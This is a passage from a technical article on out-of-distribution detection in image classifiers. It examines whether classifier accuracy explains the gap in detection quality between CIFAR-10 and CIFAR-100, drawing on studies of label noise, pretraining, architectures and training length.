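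The results for KNN and GRAM are another reason to doubt that accuracy alone explains the gap. Based on KNN's two values from the ImageNet study, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 77% would lower its score by less than 1 point, yet in the benchmark KNN scores 10.5 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The predicted loss for GRAM is almost zero. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report results for both CIFAR datasets with clean labels, using the best classifier for each detector. GRAM's AUROC falls from 94.45% on CIFAR-10 to 82.93% on CIFAR-100, and MSP's falls from 91.34% to 79.85%, so both lose 11.5 points. KNN and GRAM may well be more sensitive to mistakes on CIFAR than on ImageNet, as the lower medians for the small classifiers suggest. But it would be a strange coincidence if the number of mistakes alone made GRAM lose as much as MSP.

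The number of mistakes cannot explain why MSP's AUROC is 3 points higher on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-100. The two classifiers are about equally accurate, so the two parts have almost the same weights on both datasets. The small difference in weights alone would lower the AUROC on ImageNet-1K by less than half a point.

The scores of misclassified images could still matter. If the incorrect-versus-OOD AUROC is 50% on CIFAR-100 and 67.70% on ImageNet, MSP's correct-versus-OOD AUROC is 87.0% and 85.9%, respectively, and its whole advantage on ImageNet over CIFAR-100 comes from the misclassified images. If misclassified images are instead equally hard to separate from OOD images on both datasets, the correctly classified images must be about 4 points better separated on ImageNet. Benchmark averages alone cannot show which explanation is right.

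### Why even a perfect classifier would be unsure

More training could remove many of a classifier's mistakes, but some ID images fit more than one class. CIFAR-100 has separate classes for maples and oaks, and a 32-by-32-pixel photograph of a tree may not show which it is. On such an image, even the best possible classifier would divide its probability between the two classes and often be wrong.

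Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work out what this means for a confidence score. They consider a classifier that also trains on OOD images and has an extra class for them. If it is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it outputs the true probabilities, its highest probability among the ordinary classes is

$$\max_k p(k \mid x) = p(\text{ID} \mid x)\,\max_k p(k \mid x, \text{ID}).$$

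The first factor is the probability that image $x$ is ID. The second is the probability of the most likely class if the image is ID. A blurred tree might be ID with probability 0.98 and equally likely to be a maple or an oak, so its score is $0.98 \times 0.5 = 0.49$. A picture of an unknown object might be ID with probability 0.6 and, if it is ID, belong to one class with probability 0.95. Its score is $0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.57$, which is higher than the tree's even though all the probabilities are correct.

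An ordinary classifier has no extra class and trains on no OOD images. Its ideal output is $p(k \mid x, \text{ID})$, which lacks the first factor, so its MSP measures only how ambiguous an ID image is. Its training doesn't require low confidence on OOD images. Confidence often falls on them anyway, as a by-product of how the network treats inputs far from its training data, and this effect may differ between datasets.

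Mixing ambiguity with novelty can hurt or help detection, depending on the OOD images. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained classifiers with the extra class and tested two scores from the same network, the first factor alone and the product. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ID images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, the first factor alone wrongly accepted 12% of SVHN house numbers, and the product wrongly accepted 37%. With CIFAR-10, the figures were 2% and 8%. The product did better when the OOD images came from the other CIFAR dataset. It wrongly accepted 84% instead of 94% with the CIFAR-100 classifier, and 55% instead of 72% with the CIFAR-10 classifier.

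A likely reason is that the first factor depends on the OOD images used in training, and the other CIFAR dataset resembles the ID images more than those training images do. Class confidence then adds information. On house numbers, which the first factor already handles well, it mostly adds confusion, and it adds more on CIFAR-100, where the classifier is less sure of its classes. (These networks had seen OOD images during training, so their error rates are not comparable with those of post-hoc detectors.)

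### Is it wrong to reject a misclassified image?

Many users would like a detector to flag images that the classifier will mislabel, but the standard benchmark penalizes the detector for doing so.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, consider this a flaw in the benchmark. They point out that most work on OOD detection is motivated by the need to catch a classifier's failures, but tests whether an image comes from outside the training distribution. A detector gets credit for accepting an ID image even when the classifier mislabels it. For tests on new classes, they propose leaving out misclassified ID images. In the notation above, a benchmark would then report only $A_{\text{correct}}$.

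Jaeger and colleagues recommend averaging the error rate among accepted images over all thresholds when the broader goal is to catch every kind of failure. MSP was the best method overall in their experiments.

Two detectors can swap ranks when they must also reject images the classifier gets wrong. Yang and colleagues averaged results over 13 ImageNet networks, using web photographs from OpenImage-O as the OOD images. When all ID images counted as ID, ASH-B, a variant of ASH, had an AUROC of 90.1% and MSP had 84.6%. When the detector had to reject misclassified ID images along with the OOD images, MSP had 90.0% and ASH-B had 88.3%.

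Yang and colleagues found that on their own ImageNet-OOD set, the energy score had almost the same average AUROC as MSP, but was 1.5 points worse on correctly classified images and 7.7 points better on misclassified ones. They conclude that newer detectors improve on older benchmarks by accepting more of the classifier's mistakes, not by catching more OOD images. This makes the newer detectors worse for a user who wants to avoid wrong labels.

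There are also good reasons to want a detector that accepts misclassified ID images. Yang and colleagues note that some systems need to discover new categories, for example to collect data and learn from it. Suppose a wildlife camera sends images of possible new species to an expert. A deer that the classifier labeled an elk is not a new species, and if a quarter of ID images are misclassified, such false alarms could easily outnumber the real discoveries. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues likewise regard failing to separate misclassified ID images from OOD images as a serious weakness, because it makes detection depend on the classifier's accuracy. Still, they end by asking whether detectors should accept misclassified ID images.

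The same detector can help users avoid wrong labels and find new classes. Mistakes can score lower than correctly classified images without reducing AUROC, as long as they still score higher than OOD images. A detector that ranked all correct images first, then all mistakes, then all OOD images would have a perfect AUROC in every column of the table for MSP, KNN and GRAM. A user could then set the threshold above the mistakes to avoid wrong labels, or below them to find new classes. MSP falls well short of this ranking because it puts many mistakes among or below the OOD images. GRAM does too, because it doesn't separate mistakes from correctly classified images at all.

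Leaving out the misclassified images, as Jaeger and colleagues propose, also makes datasets harder to compare. It would keep 95% of the ID test images for the CIFAR-10 classifier but only 77% for the CIFAR-100 classifier, and those 77% are probably the easier ones. Even a classifier that learned little could have a high $A_{\text{correct}}$ on the few images it classified correctly. The comparison therefore tends to favour the less accurate classifier. If CIFAR-100 still comes out worse, as the back-calculation suggests for MSP, the true difference in separation may be larger than the figures show.

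## Correlations across ready-made models

The four classifiers in the benchmark tables differ in both ID dataset and accuracy. For a cleaner comparison, researchers can take many classifiers trained on the same ID dataset and check whether the more accurate ones give better detection. They often don't need to train any themselves, because hundreds of pretrained ImageNet classifiers are free to download.

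Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, made the best-known case that classifier accuracy matters for detection. They considered the question in their subtitle, whether a good classifier is all you need, and found too little evidence to answer no. They studied open-set recognition, which is closely related to OOD detection and involves spotting images from classes left out of training. For example, a network might learn six of CIFAR-10's ten classes and then have to flag pictures of the other four. Those pictures have the same size and style as the ID ones, so the task is a hard form of near-OOD detection.

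### The case for accuracy

Vaze and colleagues first tested a small network on five open-set benchmarks. The easiest used MNIST digits, and the hardest used Tiny ImageNet, where the network learned 20 classes and had to flag images from 180 others. They tried three training methods on each, including ordinary training with MSP as the score. Across all the results, accuracy and AUROC had a Pearson correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

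This coefficient is weak evidence about the role of accuracy because it combines results from different benchmarks. MNIST digits are easy to classify and unfamiliar digits are easy to flag, while both tasks are hard on Tiny ImageNet. The drop in detection quality from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 is another example of this pattern, so the pattern can't explain it.

The ImageNet experiment by Vaze and colleagues avoids this problem, since every network has the same 1,000 ID classes. The OOD images came from ImageNet-21K, which contains ImageNet-1K. They picked 1,000 "easy" classes that are far from the ID classes in its tree of categories, and 1,000 "hard" ones that are close. Across several families of networks, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.63 for the easy classes and 0.88 for the hard ones. Within the ResNet family, the correlation across five networks of different depths was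 at least 0.99 for both. For four small ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the correlation was 0.97, though their accuracies spanned only about three points.

They then raised accuracy deliberately. The table shows their results on Tiny ImageNet, with the highest logit as the detection score. Each row keeps most of the improvements from the rows above it.

| Training | ID accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
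|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data, basic recipe | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 passes, better learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Stronger random distortion of training images | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 passes, gradual start | 82.5 | 78.4 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Five networks combined | 85.3 | 84.0 |

Accuracy and AUROC rise together in every row, with a correlation of 0.93 over the whole experiment. AUROC rises by 0.69 points for each point of accuracy. At that rate, the 18-point difference in accuracy between the benchmark's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers would produce a 12-point difference in AUROC, which is about the difference seen with MSP. This is probably the best evidence so far for the accuracy explanation.

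But the rate varies widely. The second row adds 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 points of AUROC. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards targets slightly below full certainty, adds only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.6 points of AUROC. It improves detection about seven times as much per point of accuracy as the second row does, so it must do something besides reduce mistakes. Without the last two rows, the rate falls to 0.48 and the predicted CIFAR gap falls to less than 9 points.

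Some of the remaining gain may come from having fewer misclassified images in the ID test set. With the values used in the previous section, that effect is 0.23 to 0.41 points of AUROC per point of accuracy, which could account for half or more of the 0.48.

The results across class divisions are another reason for caution. Vaze and colleagues randomly divided Tiny ImageNet into known and unknown classes five times. With ordinary training and MSP, the standard deviation across the divisions was 4.8 points for accuracy but only 1.4 for AUROC. If AUROC changed by 0.69 points for each point of accuracy, the differences in accuracy alone would give it a standard deviation of 3.3. The unknown classes also changed with each division, which may hide part of the effect.

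### Why accuracy might help

Vaze and colleagues offer a mechanism based on the length of the feature vector. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for an image with features $a$ and correct class $c$ is

$$L = -w_c \cdot a + \log \sum_j e^{w_j \cdot a},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight vector of class $j$ and the biases are zero. If the correct class has the highest logit, making $a$ longer lowers the loss. If a wrong class is clearly ahead, making $a$ longer raises it. Training therefore lengthens the features of images the network is sure about and keeps those of confusing images short. If the network treats unfamiliar images as confusing, they too will have short features and low logits.

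A network with only two penultimate features, trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, had an accuracy of 77% and an AUROC of 80% after 15 passes through the data. After 200 passes, its accuracy was 95% and its AUROC was 91%. The features of known classes had grown much more than those of unknown ones. This run is better evidence than a correlation across different networks because the network and the images stayed the same, although longer training may change more than accuracy.

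The weak step is the assumption that unfamiliar images confuse the network. The loss contains no OOD images, so training doesn't directly keep their features short. Vaze and colleagues' own tests show that the assumption can fail. With a CIFAR-100 classifier and the highest logit as the score, AUROC was 77.7% for CIFAR-10 images but 73.5% for random noise, which looks nothing like the training data. A stronger CIFAR-100 classifier scored about 5 points higher on both, but noise was still harder to detect.

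Most of the gap in detection quality between the datasets also remains when the classifiers are strong. Vaze and colleagues used well-trained networks of the same design for both CIFAR datasets. With the highest logit as the detection score, the average AUROC over six OOD sets was 95.1% for CIFAR-10 and 80.8% for CIFAR-100.

### 525 ImageNet classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) ran the largest study of ready-made models, *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*. They tested 525 ImageNet-1K classifiers, mostly with MSP, on OOD images from ImageNet-21K. They removed OOD classes that overlap with ID classes. For example, they removed "bear" because it includes the ID class "brown bear". They kept lookalikes such as the viceroy butterfly, which every classifier mistook for a monarch more than half the time.

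A fixed OOD set can favour some networks over others. The images in ImageNet-O, an earlier test set, were chosen because they fooled a ResNet-50, and ResNet-50 does worse on it than any of the other 524 classifiers. Galil and colleagues therefore built a separate test for each classifier. They ranked the OOD classes by the average confidence the classifier gave to 150 images of each. From this ranking they took 11 groups of 1,000 classes, as levels 0 (easiest) to 10 (hardest), and measured AUROC on 50 other images per class. Each level is at the same position in every classifier's ranking, but its classes can differ between classifiers.

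The Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC, which compares their rankings instead of their raw values, was between 0.6 and 0.73 at levels 0 to 8. For the average over all levels, it was 0.65. If both measures follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.65 means that the more accurate of two randomly chosen classifiers is also the better detector about 73% of the time.

Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, the correlation was only 0.34 to 0.43. It is tempting to conclude that accuracy stops mattering once a classifier is good enough, but a correlation also shrinks when the range of accuracies does. Let $r$ be the correlation among all the classifiers and $u$ the standard deviation of accuracy in the selected group divided by that in the whole set. If the underlying relationship is the same everywhere, the correlation in the selected group is

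$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

For the top fifth of a normal distribution, $u$ is about 0.47. Correlations of 0.60 and 0.73 then shrink to 0.33 and 0.45, almost exactly the range that Galil and colleagues found. The match is approximate because the formula is for Pearson correlations. The drop is not evidence that the relationship weakens among the most accurate models, but the lower correlation does make accuracy a poor guide for choosing among them.

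Galil and colleagues also measured how well each classifier's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This measure's correlation with OOD detection was 0.4 to 0.5 across all the classifiers and 0.54 to 0.77 in the top fifth, where it was a better predictor than accuracy. A narrower range of accuracies wouldn't be expected to cause such a rise. When MSP is the detector, how a strong classifier spreads its confidence seems to matter more than its accuracy.

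### Does the sign change at large scale?

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), two of whom had worked on the 2022 study, reached a different conclusion in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. They report that as ID accuracy rises, OOD detection improves on small datasets but gets worse on large ones.

Their small-scale results are less consistent than that summary suggests. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over six OOD sets, for each of four ways they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

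| Training on CIFAR-10 | ID accuracy (%) | MSP AUROC (%) | Energy AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 95.81 | 87.82 | 83.48 |
| Ordinary | 95.45 | 93.41 | 94.53 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.16 | 98.57 | 98.57 |
| ARPL+CS | 91.02 | 93.07 | 95.18 |

MixUp gives the highest accuracy and by far the worst detection. Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to make maximally uncertain predictions on extra OOD images, detects best but loses a little accuracy. ARPL+CS, which trains with artificial confusing examples, lowers accuracy by more than 4 points and leaves MSP almost unchanged. A change in training can therefore move detection by 10 points while accuracy barely changes or moves the other way. These methods are all designed for something other than accuracy, so the results don't show that higher accuracy harms detection.

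The negative correlation on large datasets may come partly from a different meaning of "out-of-distribution". Wang and colleagues distinguish new classes from familiar classes in a new style, and at large scale they associate OOD detection with new styles. Their test images include ImageNet-C, which contains blurred and otherwise corrupted ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes. A classifier that confidently recognises a painted goldfish is classifying it correctly but failing to detect the new style. Under the definitions used here, the painting is not OOD, because goldfish is a familiar class.

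Wang and colleagues recognise this tension and propose a new metric to address it. If better classifiers also handle new styles better, we should expect a negative correlation on such images. This wouldn't contradict the positive correlations that Vaze and colleagues and Galil and colleagues found with new classes.

### Ten architectures, five detectors

The choice of detector can also reverse the result. Kim and colleagues ran the same benchmark on ten ImageNet networks, all trained only on ImageNet-1K. Five are listed below, with AUROC averaged over the five OOD sets.

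| AUROC (%) | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.00 | 81.21 | 80.62 | 79.33 | 80.33 |
| Energy | 81.33 | 83.71 | 72.05 | 64.20 | 57.63 |
| SCALE | 86.66 | 90.24 | 68.31 | 63.58 | 64.32 |
| KNN | 76.18 | 81.69 | 84.01 | 85.67 | 86.61 |
| Mahalanobis | 51.56 | 66.58 | 86.77 | 86.74 | 87.30 |

MobileNetV2 is a small network for devices with little computing power. ViT and Swin are transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them, and ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt are usually several points more accurate than ResNet-50. From ResNet-50 to Swin-B, the energy score loses almost 20 points, MSP loses 2, and Mahalanobis gains 20. The choice of score therefore determines whether better classifiers appear to make better or worse detectors.

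Across all ten networks, the AUROCs of energy and Mahalanobis have a Pearson correlation of about −0.59. This limits how strongly accuracy can correlate with both, whatever the accuracies are. If accuracy had a correlation of at least $c$ with each AUROC, for some positive $c$, the correlation between the two AUROCs would be at least $2c^2 - 1$. Setting this equal to −0.59 gives $c \approx 0.45$. So on these networks, neither accuracy nor any other single measure of network quality can have a correlation above about 0.45 with both AUROCs.

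Kim and colleagues attribute SCALE's collapse to negative features. SCALE uses the ratio of the sum of all features to the sum of the largest ones, which works as intended only if no feature is negative, as in a ResNet. The features of ViT and Swin are centred on zero, so positive and negative ones cancel in the sum.

The two toy images used earlier to explain SCALE had features 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4, and 0, 0, 1, 1 and 10. The ratio of the sum of the features to the largest feature was 3 for the first image and 1.2 for the second. If some of the features are negative, so that the images have 2, −2, 2, −2 and 4, and 0, 0, 1, −1 and 10, the sums are 4 and 10. These equal the largest features, so both ratios are 1 and no longer distinguish the images.

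Kim and colleagues fix this by ignoring the signs when they compute the ratio, which brings back 3 and 1.2 in the example. The fix raises SCALE's average AUROC from 63.58% to 77.51% on Swin-B and from 51.24% to 81.05% on SwinV2-B, a revised version of Swin-B, without changing the classifiers or their accuracy. It makes no difference to AUROC on DeiT3-B, another transformer.

Cancellation can't fully explain the poor results on Swin-B, because the energy score has no such ratio and also does badly there. Part of the reason follows from the identity given earlier, $S_{\text{energy}} = \max_k z_k - \log S_{\text{MSP}}$. The term $-\log S_{\text{MSP}}$ is larger when the classifier is less sure, so it tends to raise the scores of OOD images more than those of ID images. This makes little difference on ResNet-50, where the highest logit alone has an AUROC of 84.00% and energy has 83.71%. On Swin-B,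 the highest logit has 72.15% and energy only 64.20%. Even the highest logit does worse than MSP on Swin-B, which the identity doesn't explain.

Architecture alone doesn't determine which score works better. Galil and colleagues found that replacing MSP with the highest logit worsened detection for most of their 525 classifiers but improved it by 10.6% for their best one, a large ViT. The same replacement lowers the AUROC of Kim and colleagues' ViT-B/16 from 80.62% to 77.08%. The two ViTs differ in size and probably in training.

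### Pretraining as a separate case

Many accurate classifiers are first trained on a large general collection of images and then fine-tuned on the ID dataset. This can improve both accuracy and features, but the first round of training may also include the classes the network will later have to flag. In Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, a ViT didn't fit the trend, and they noted that it had been trained on the "unseen" classes before fine-tuning.

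In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K on each CIFAR dataset, with the other as the OOD set. Their best model, a hybrid of a ResNet and a ViT, had an accuracy of 98.70% on CIFAR-10 and 91.71% on CIFAR-100. With Mahalanobis as the detector, its AUROC was 98.52% on CIFAR-10 and 96.23% on CIFAR-100, a difference of only about 2 points. The previous best AUROC for CIFAR-100 was about 85%.

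Detectors may not be able to improve much beyond an AUROC of 96%. One member of the team picked out the CIFAR-10 images by hand from several thousand CIFAR images and also reached about 96%. Some of the images are ambiguous or mislabelled. For example, CIFAR-10's "automobile" class includes vans that look like CIFAR-100's buses, and one CIFAR-10 image labelled "cat" shows a fox.

For MSP, the gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 shrinks less evenly. Compared with Kim and colleagues' ResNet-18s, which had no pretraining, it falls from 11 points to less than 2 on SVHN house numbers and from 10 to 3 on Textures. It falls only from 11 to 9 on the scenes of Places365, and from 8 to 6 with the other CIFAR dataset as the OOD set. The accuracy gap also shrinks, from 18 points to 7, so these results alone can't separate the effect of accuracy from the other benefits of pretraining.

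Comparing networks of similar accuracy helps. These are Fort and colleagues' results for CIFAR-100 classifiers with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set.

| Network | Pretraining | ID accuracy (%) | MSP AUROC (%) | Mahalanobis AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R101x3 (a large ResNet) | with labels | 91.55 | 83.69 | 90.10 |
| ViT-B/16 | with labels | 90.95 | 91.89 | 95.53 |
| MLP-Mixer | with labels | 90.40 | 90.22 | 95.31 |
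| ViT-B/16, stopped early | with labels | 88.71 | 88.82 | 93.05 |
| ViT-B/16 (DINO) | without labels | 88.95 | 81.25 | 88.78 |

Accuracy seems to explain some of the variation. With longer fine-tuning, the ViT's accuracy rises by 2 points and both detectors' scores rise by about 3. But BiT's MSP score is 8 points lower than the fully fine-tuned ViT's, even though BiT is slightly more accurate. The gap is larger on CIFAR-10, where a smaller BiT and the MLP-Mixer have nearly equal accuracies (97.47% and 97.58%) but MSP scores of 85.87% and 96.28%.

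Exposure to the OOD classes can't explain these differences either, since BiT, ViT and the MLP-Mixer were all pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which covers animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10. Exposure also doesn't guarantee a benefit. On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the smaller BiT does no better with MSP than Kim and colleagues' ResNet-18, which had no pretraining and lower accuracy but scored 86.13%.

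Fort and colleagues' experiment with CLIP supports the same conclusion. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, which almost certainly included cats and trucks. It can classify images into any list of named classes without fine-tuning. When they gave it only the names of CIFAR-100's classes, its AUROC for flagging CIFAR-10 images was 69.49%. When they added the names of CIFAR-10's classes as alternatives, it rose to 94.68%. CLIP's features could evidently separate the two datasets, but its confidence separated them poorly without the CIFAR-10 class names.

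Exposure may still help, though it isn't enough. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of ImageNet classifiers that differed only in whether they had pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and found that pretraining improved detection, especially for the easier OOD classes. Those OOD classes came from ImageNet-21K, so the pretrained networks had an advantage they wouldn't have on unfamiliar classes. Wang and colleagues suspect that Outlier Exposure's success on CIFAR-10 similarly comes largely from overlap between the extra training images and the OOD test images. The method lost its advantage in their ImageNet tests.

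Kim and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that exposure isn't necessary, at least on ImageNet. Their Swin-B, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B were trained only on ImageNet-1K, and Mahalanobis reached about 87% on all three. When Vaze and colleagues tested bird species, they also avoided exposure by pretraining on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. The highest logit had an AUROC of 88.3% for species unlike the known ones and 79.3% for similar species. A more decisive test for CIFAR would be to repeat Fort and colleagues' experiment after removing all pictures of the OOD classes from the pretraining collection.

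That leaves feature quality as the most plausible reason why networks with similar accuracy and the same pretraining data differ so much. The ViT pretrained with labels detected out-of-distribution inputs better than the one pretrained without them, by 4 points with Mahalanobis and almost 8 with MSP, at nearly equal accuracy. But feature quality can explain this difference only if it is measured separately from detection, for example by how tightly the features of each class cluster. The extreme form of this clustering is called neural collapse.

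### What a correlation across mixed models can show

The correlations are useful for choosing among unfamiliar networks to use with MSP. A classifier with much higher accuracy is usually the better choice, whatever causes the correlations. This advice doesn't apply to energy or SCALE, for which the type of network may matter far more.

The correlations are much weaker evidence that accuracy itself improves detection. More accurate networks tend to be larger and newer, and to have been trained for longer and often on more data. Any of these differences could improve both accuracy and detection. Galil and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's outputs, also improves detection. If distilled networks are also more accurate, they strengthen the correlation whether or not accuracy contributes to the better detection. Many of the 525 classifiers also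 share an architecture or a training recipe, so they are not independent tests.

Even a perfect correlation among CIFAR-100 classifiers wouldn't show why they do worse than CIFAR-10 classifiers, since the classes and the number of images per class differ too. Fort and colleagues' ViT, which comes closest to a direct comparison, has an accuracy of 90.95% when fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and an MSP score of 91.89% with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scores 86.13% with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. It is a standard ResNet-18, a type that averages 95.06% accuracy. Of these two models, the one trained on the harder dataset is the less accurate classifier but the better detector. To find out what accuracy contributes, researchers have to hold more factors constant, as Krumpl and colleagues did by keeping the architecture fixed and changing only the training.

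## Experiments that change the training and keep the images fixed

Researchers can make a classifier less accurate without changing the images by giving some of the training images wrong labels. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues produced most of their 396 classifiers this way. They tested every classifier against correct labels, so the wrong labels affected only training. If poor learning worsens detection, AUROC should fall as the share of wrong labels rises.

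### Wrong labels

The study uses four tasks, each with both correct labels and labels that contain real errors: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs from shopping websites. For the labels with errors, three crowd workers labeled each CIFAR image. On CIFAR-10, a majority vote gives 9% wrong labels, a random choice among the three answers gives 17%, and the worst of the three gives 40%.

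For each of the six sets of real errors, the team made two artificial sets with the same share of wrong labels. The first mixes up the same classes as often as the real errors do, but on randomly chosen images. In the second, both the images and the wrong classes are random. Including the correct labels, there are 22 label sets. On each set, the team trained three kinds of small network (a ResNet-18, an MLP-Mixer and a compact transformer) three times each and saved each network at two stages. They then ran 20 detectors on every classifier and took the median AUROC over seven OOD sets, which range from handwritten digits to satellite pictures and food.

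When 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC across all classifiers and detectors fell by more than 5 points. The next table shows the best AUROC for each of five detectors across the 18 classifiers trained on each label set.

| Best AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10, correct labels | CIFAR-10, 9% wrong (human) | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong (human) | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong (random) | CIFAR-100, correct labels |
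|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.34 | 85.19 | 82.48 | 80.09 | 79.85 |
| Energy | 91.31 | 84.87 | 83.04 | 77.40 | 81.41 |
| KNN | 93.63 | 90.07 | 86.30 | 84.14 | 83.29 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.07 | 87.93 | 86.74 | 89.20 | 80.10 |
| GRAM | 94.45 | 89.49 | 88.60 | 87.98 | 82.93 |

When 40% of the training labels are wrong, MSP and KNN do almost as badly on CIFAR-10 as they do on CIFAR-100 with correct labels. For these two detectors, then, bad learning can produce a gap almost as large as the one between the datasets. GRAM and Mahalanobis still score 5 to 9 points higher on the mislabeled CIFAR-10 than on the correctly labeled CIFAR-100, so something else must also make CIFAR-100 hard for them. The comparison is rough because the classifiers' accuracies don't match, and choosing the best of 18 classifiers by test score inflates every result.

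Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also computed the Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC for each detector. It was strongest for MSP and generally weaker for detectors that use earlier layers of the network. GRAM and the version of Mahalanobis that uses several layers lost the least AUROC as accuracy fell. MSP's correlation is strong partly because misclassified images get low MSP scores. Each correlation is computed across all the datasets together, so it includes the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that accuracy is supposed to explain.

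GRAM's steadiness depends on the network. It scored best with ResNet-18s, and with the other two kinds of network it often scored below 50%, which is worse than guessing.

### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

The most informative comparison in the study is between different kinds of error. For a given dataset and share of wrong labels, human, class-based and random errors led to comparable accuracy, but they did not harm detection equally. These are the best scores on CIFAR-100:

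| Best AUROC (%) | Correct labels | 40% wrong (human) | 40% wrong (class-based) | 40% wrong (random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.85 | 70.92 | 69.61 | 66.92 |
| Energy | 81.41 | 73.65 | 73.01 | 67.42 |
| KNN | 83.29 | 75.67 | 76.48 | 71.35 |
| GRAM | 82.93 | 76.31 | 80.24 | 82.64 |

Random label errors are the most harmful kind for most of the 20 detectors, including MSP, energy and KNN. For GRAM they are the least harmful, and 40% random errors barely lower its performance. On Clothing1M, GRAM even did better with 38% random errors (95.37%) than with correct labels (91.04%).

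"Comparable" here means that a statistical test found no kind of error that reliably gave higher accuracy than another, which is weaker than showing that the accuracies are equal. But an accuracy difference probably doesn't explain energy's 6-point AUROC difference between human and random errors. Vaze and colleagues found a rate of 0.69 points of AUROC per point of accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. At that rate, the accuracies would have to differ by about 9 points, and the test would probably have detected that.

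The difference probably arises because a network can learn the pattern in human labeling errors. People mislabel confusing pictures and similar classes, so a network trained on their labels can learn to assign lower confidence to those images and stay confident about the rest. Random errors have no such pattern, which would explain why they lower the network's confidence on all ID images. Wrong labels therefore affect both a classifier's accuracy and how its confidence varies across images, and either effect can make detection worse.

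Wrong labels can also affect a detector directly, as with Mahalanobis, which computes its class averages from labelled images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared averages from the large, mislabelled training set with those from a small, correctly labelled set. Mahalanobis did better with the mislabelled set, so for this step the number of images mattered more than clean labels. GRAM did slightly better with the small, clean set.

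Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, tried to repair the damage with six established methods for training a good classifier on bad labels, using KNN as the detector. These methods are known to restore accuracy, but they were largely ineffective for detection. Al Azad and Ibrahim argue that the methods correct the network's output probabilities but leave its features, which KNN depends on, distorted.

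During training, their own method takes each batch of images and finds as many main directions $Q$ in feature space as there are classes (fewer if there are very many classes). It splits the feature matrix $H$ into the part along those directions, $QQ^{\top}H$, and a remainder, and it penalises the length of each image's remainder. They report much better detection than with existing detectors, especially when many labels are wrong. Their verdict on existing detectors deserves some caution because they were promoting a new method, but it fits the results for the different kinds of error.

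### Stopping early and training longer

Networks tend to memorise wrong labels late in training, so Humblot-Renaux and colleagues saved each network when its accuracy on a separate set of correctly labelled images was highest, and again at the end of training. Almost all detectors worked better with the earlier version, which supports the accuracy explanation because that version was chosen for its accuracy.

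Early stopping complicates the result. With it, AUROC could fall more for each point of accuracy lost to wrong labels. For most detectors, accuracy also predicted AUROC less well in the early-stopped networks than in the final ones. Shorter training also leaves a network less confident, which separately affects detectors.

Accuracy and detection diverge more clearly when networks train for longer with correct labels. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained WideResNet-40-2, a network with 40 extra-wide layers, on CIFAR-10. They trained three networks at each of seven lengths between 50 and 500 epochs (passes through the data). Accuracy rose with every increase in length, but AUROC for detecting SVHN house numbers seemed to drop beyond 200 epochs.

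The experiment used only one ID dataset and one OOD set. AUROC also varied much more than accuracy between networks trained for the same length of time, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Each training length used separate networks, and the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, fell gradually over the whole planned length. A 500-epoch network at its 200th epoch therefore differs from a finished 200-epoch network.

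The drop doesn't conflict with the gains that Vaze and colleagues saw from longer training. Their small CIFAR-10 network improved between 15 and 200 epochs, before the point where Tajwar and colleagues saw a decline. On Tiny ImageNet, detection still improved at 600 epochs, but accuracy was also still rising, by almost 3 points, and the training images were strongly distorted, which makes them harder to memorise. Longer training may help while the network still has a lot to learn. After that, the loss can still fall because the network grows more confident about images it already classifies correctly, and nothing in the loss keeps the scores of OOD images low.

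### Fifty-six recipes for one network

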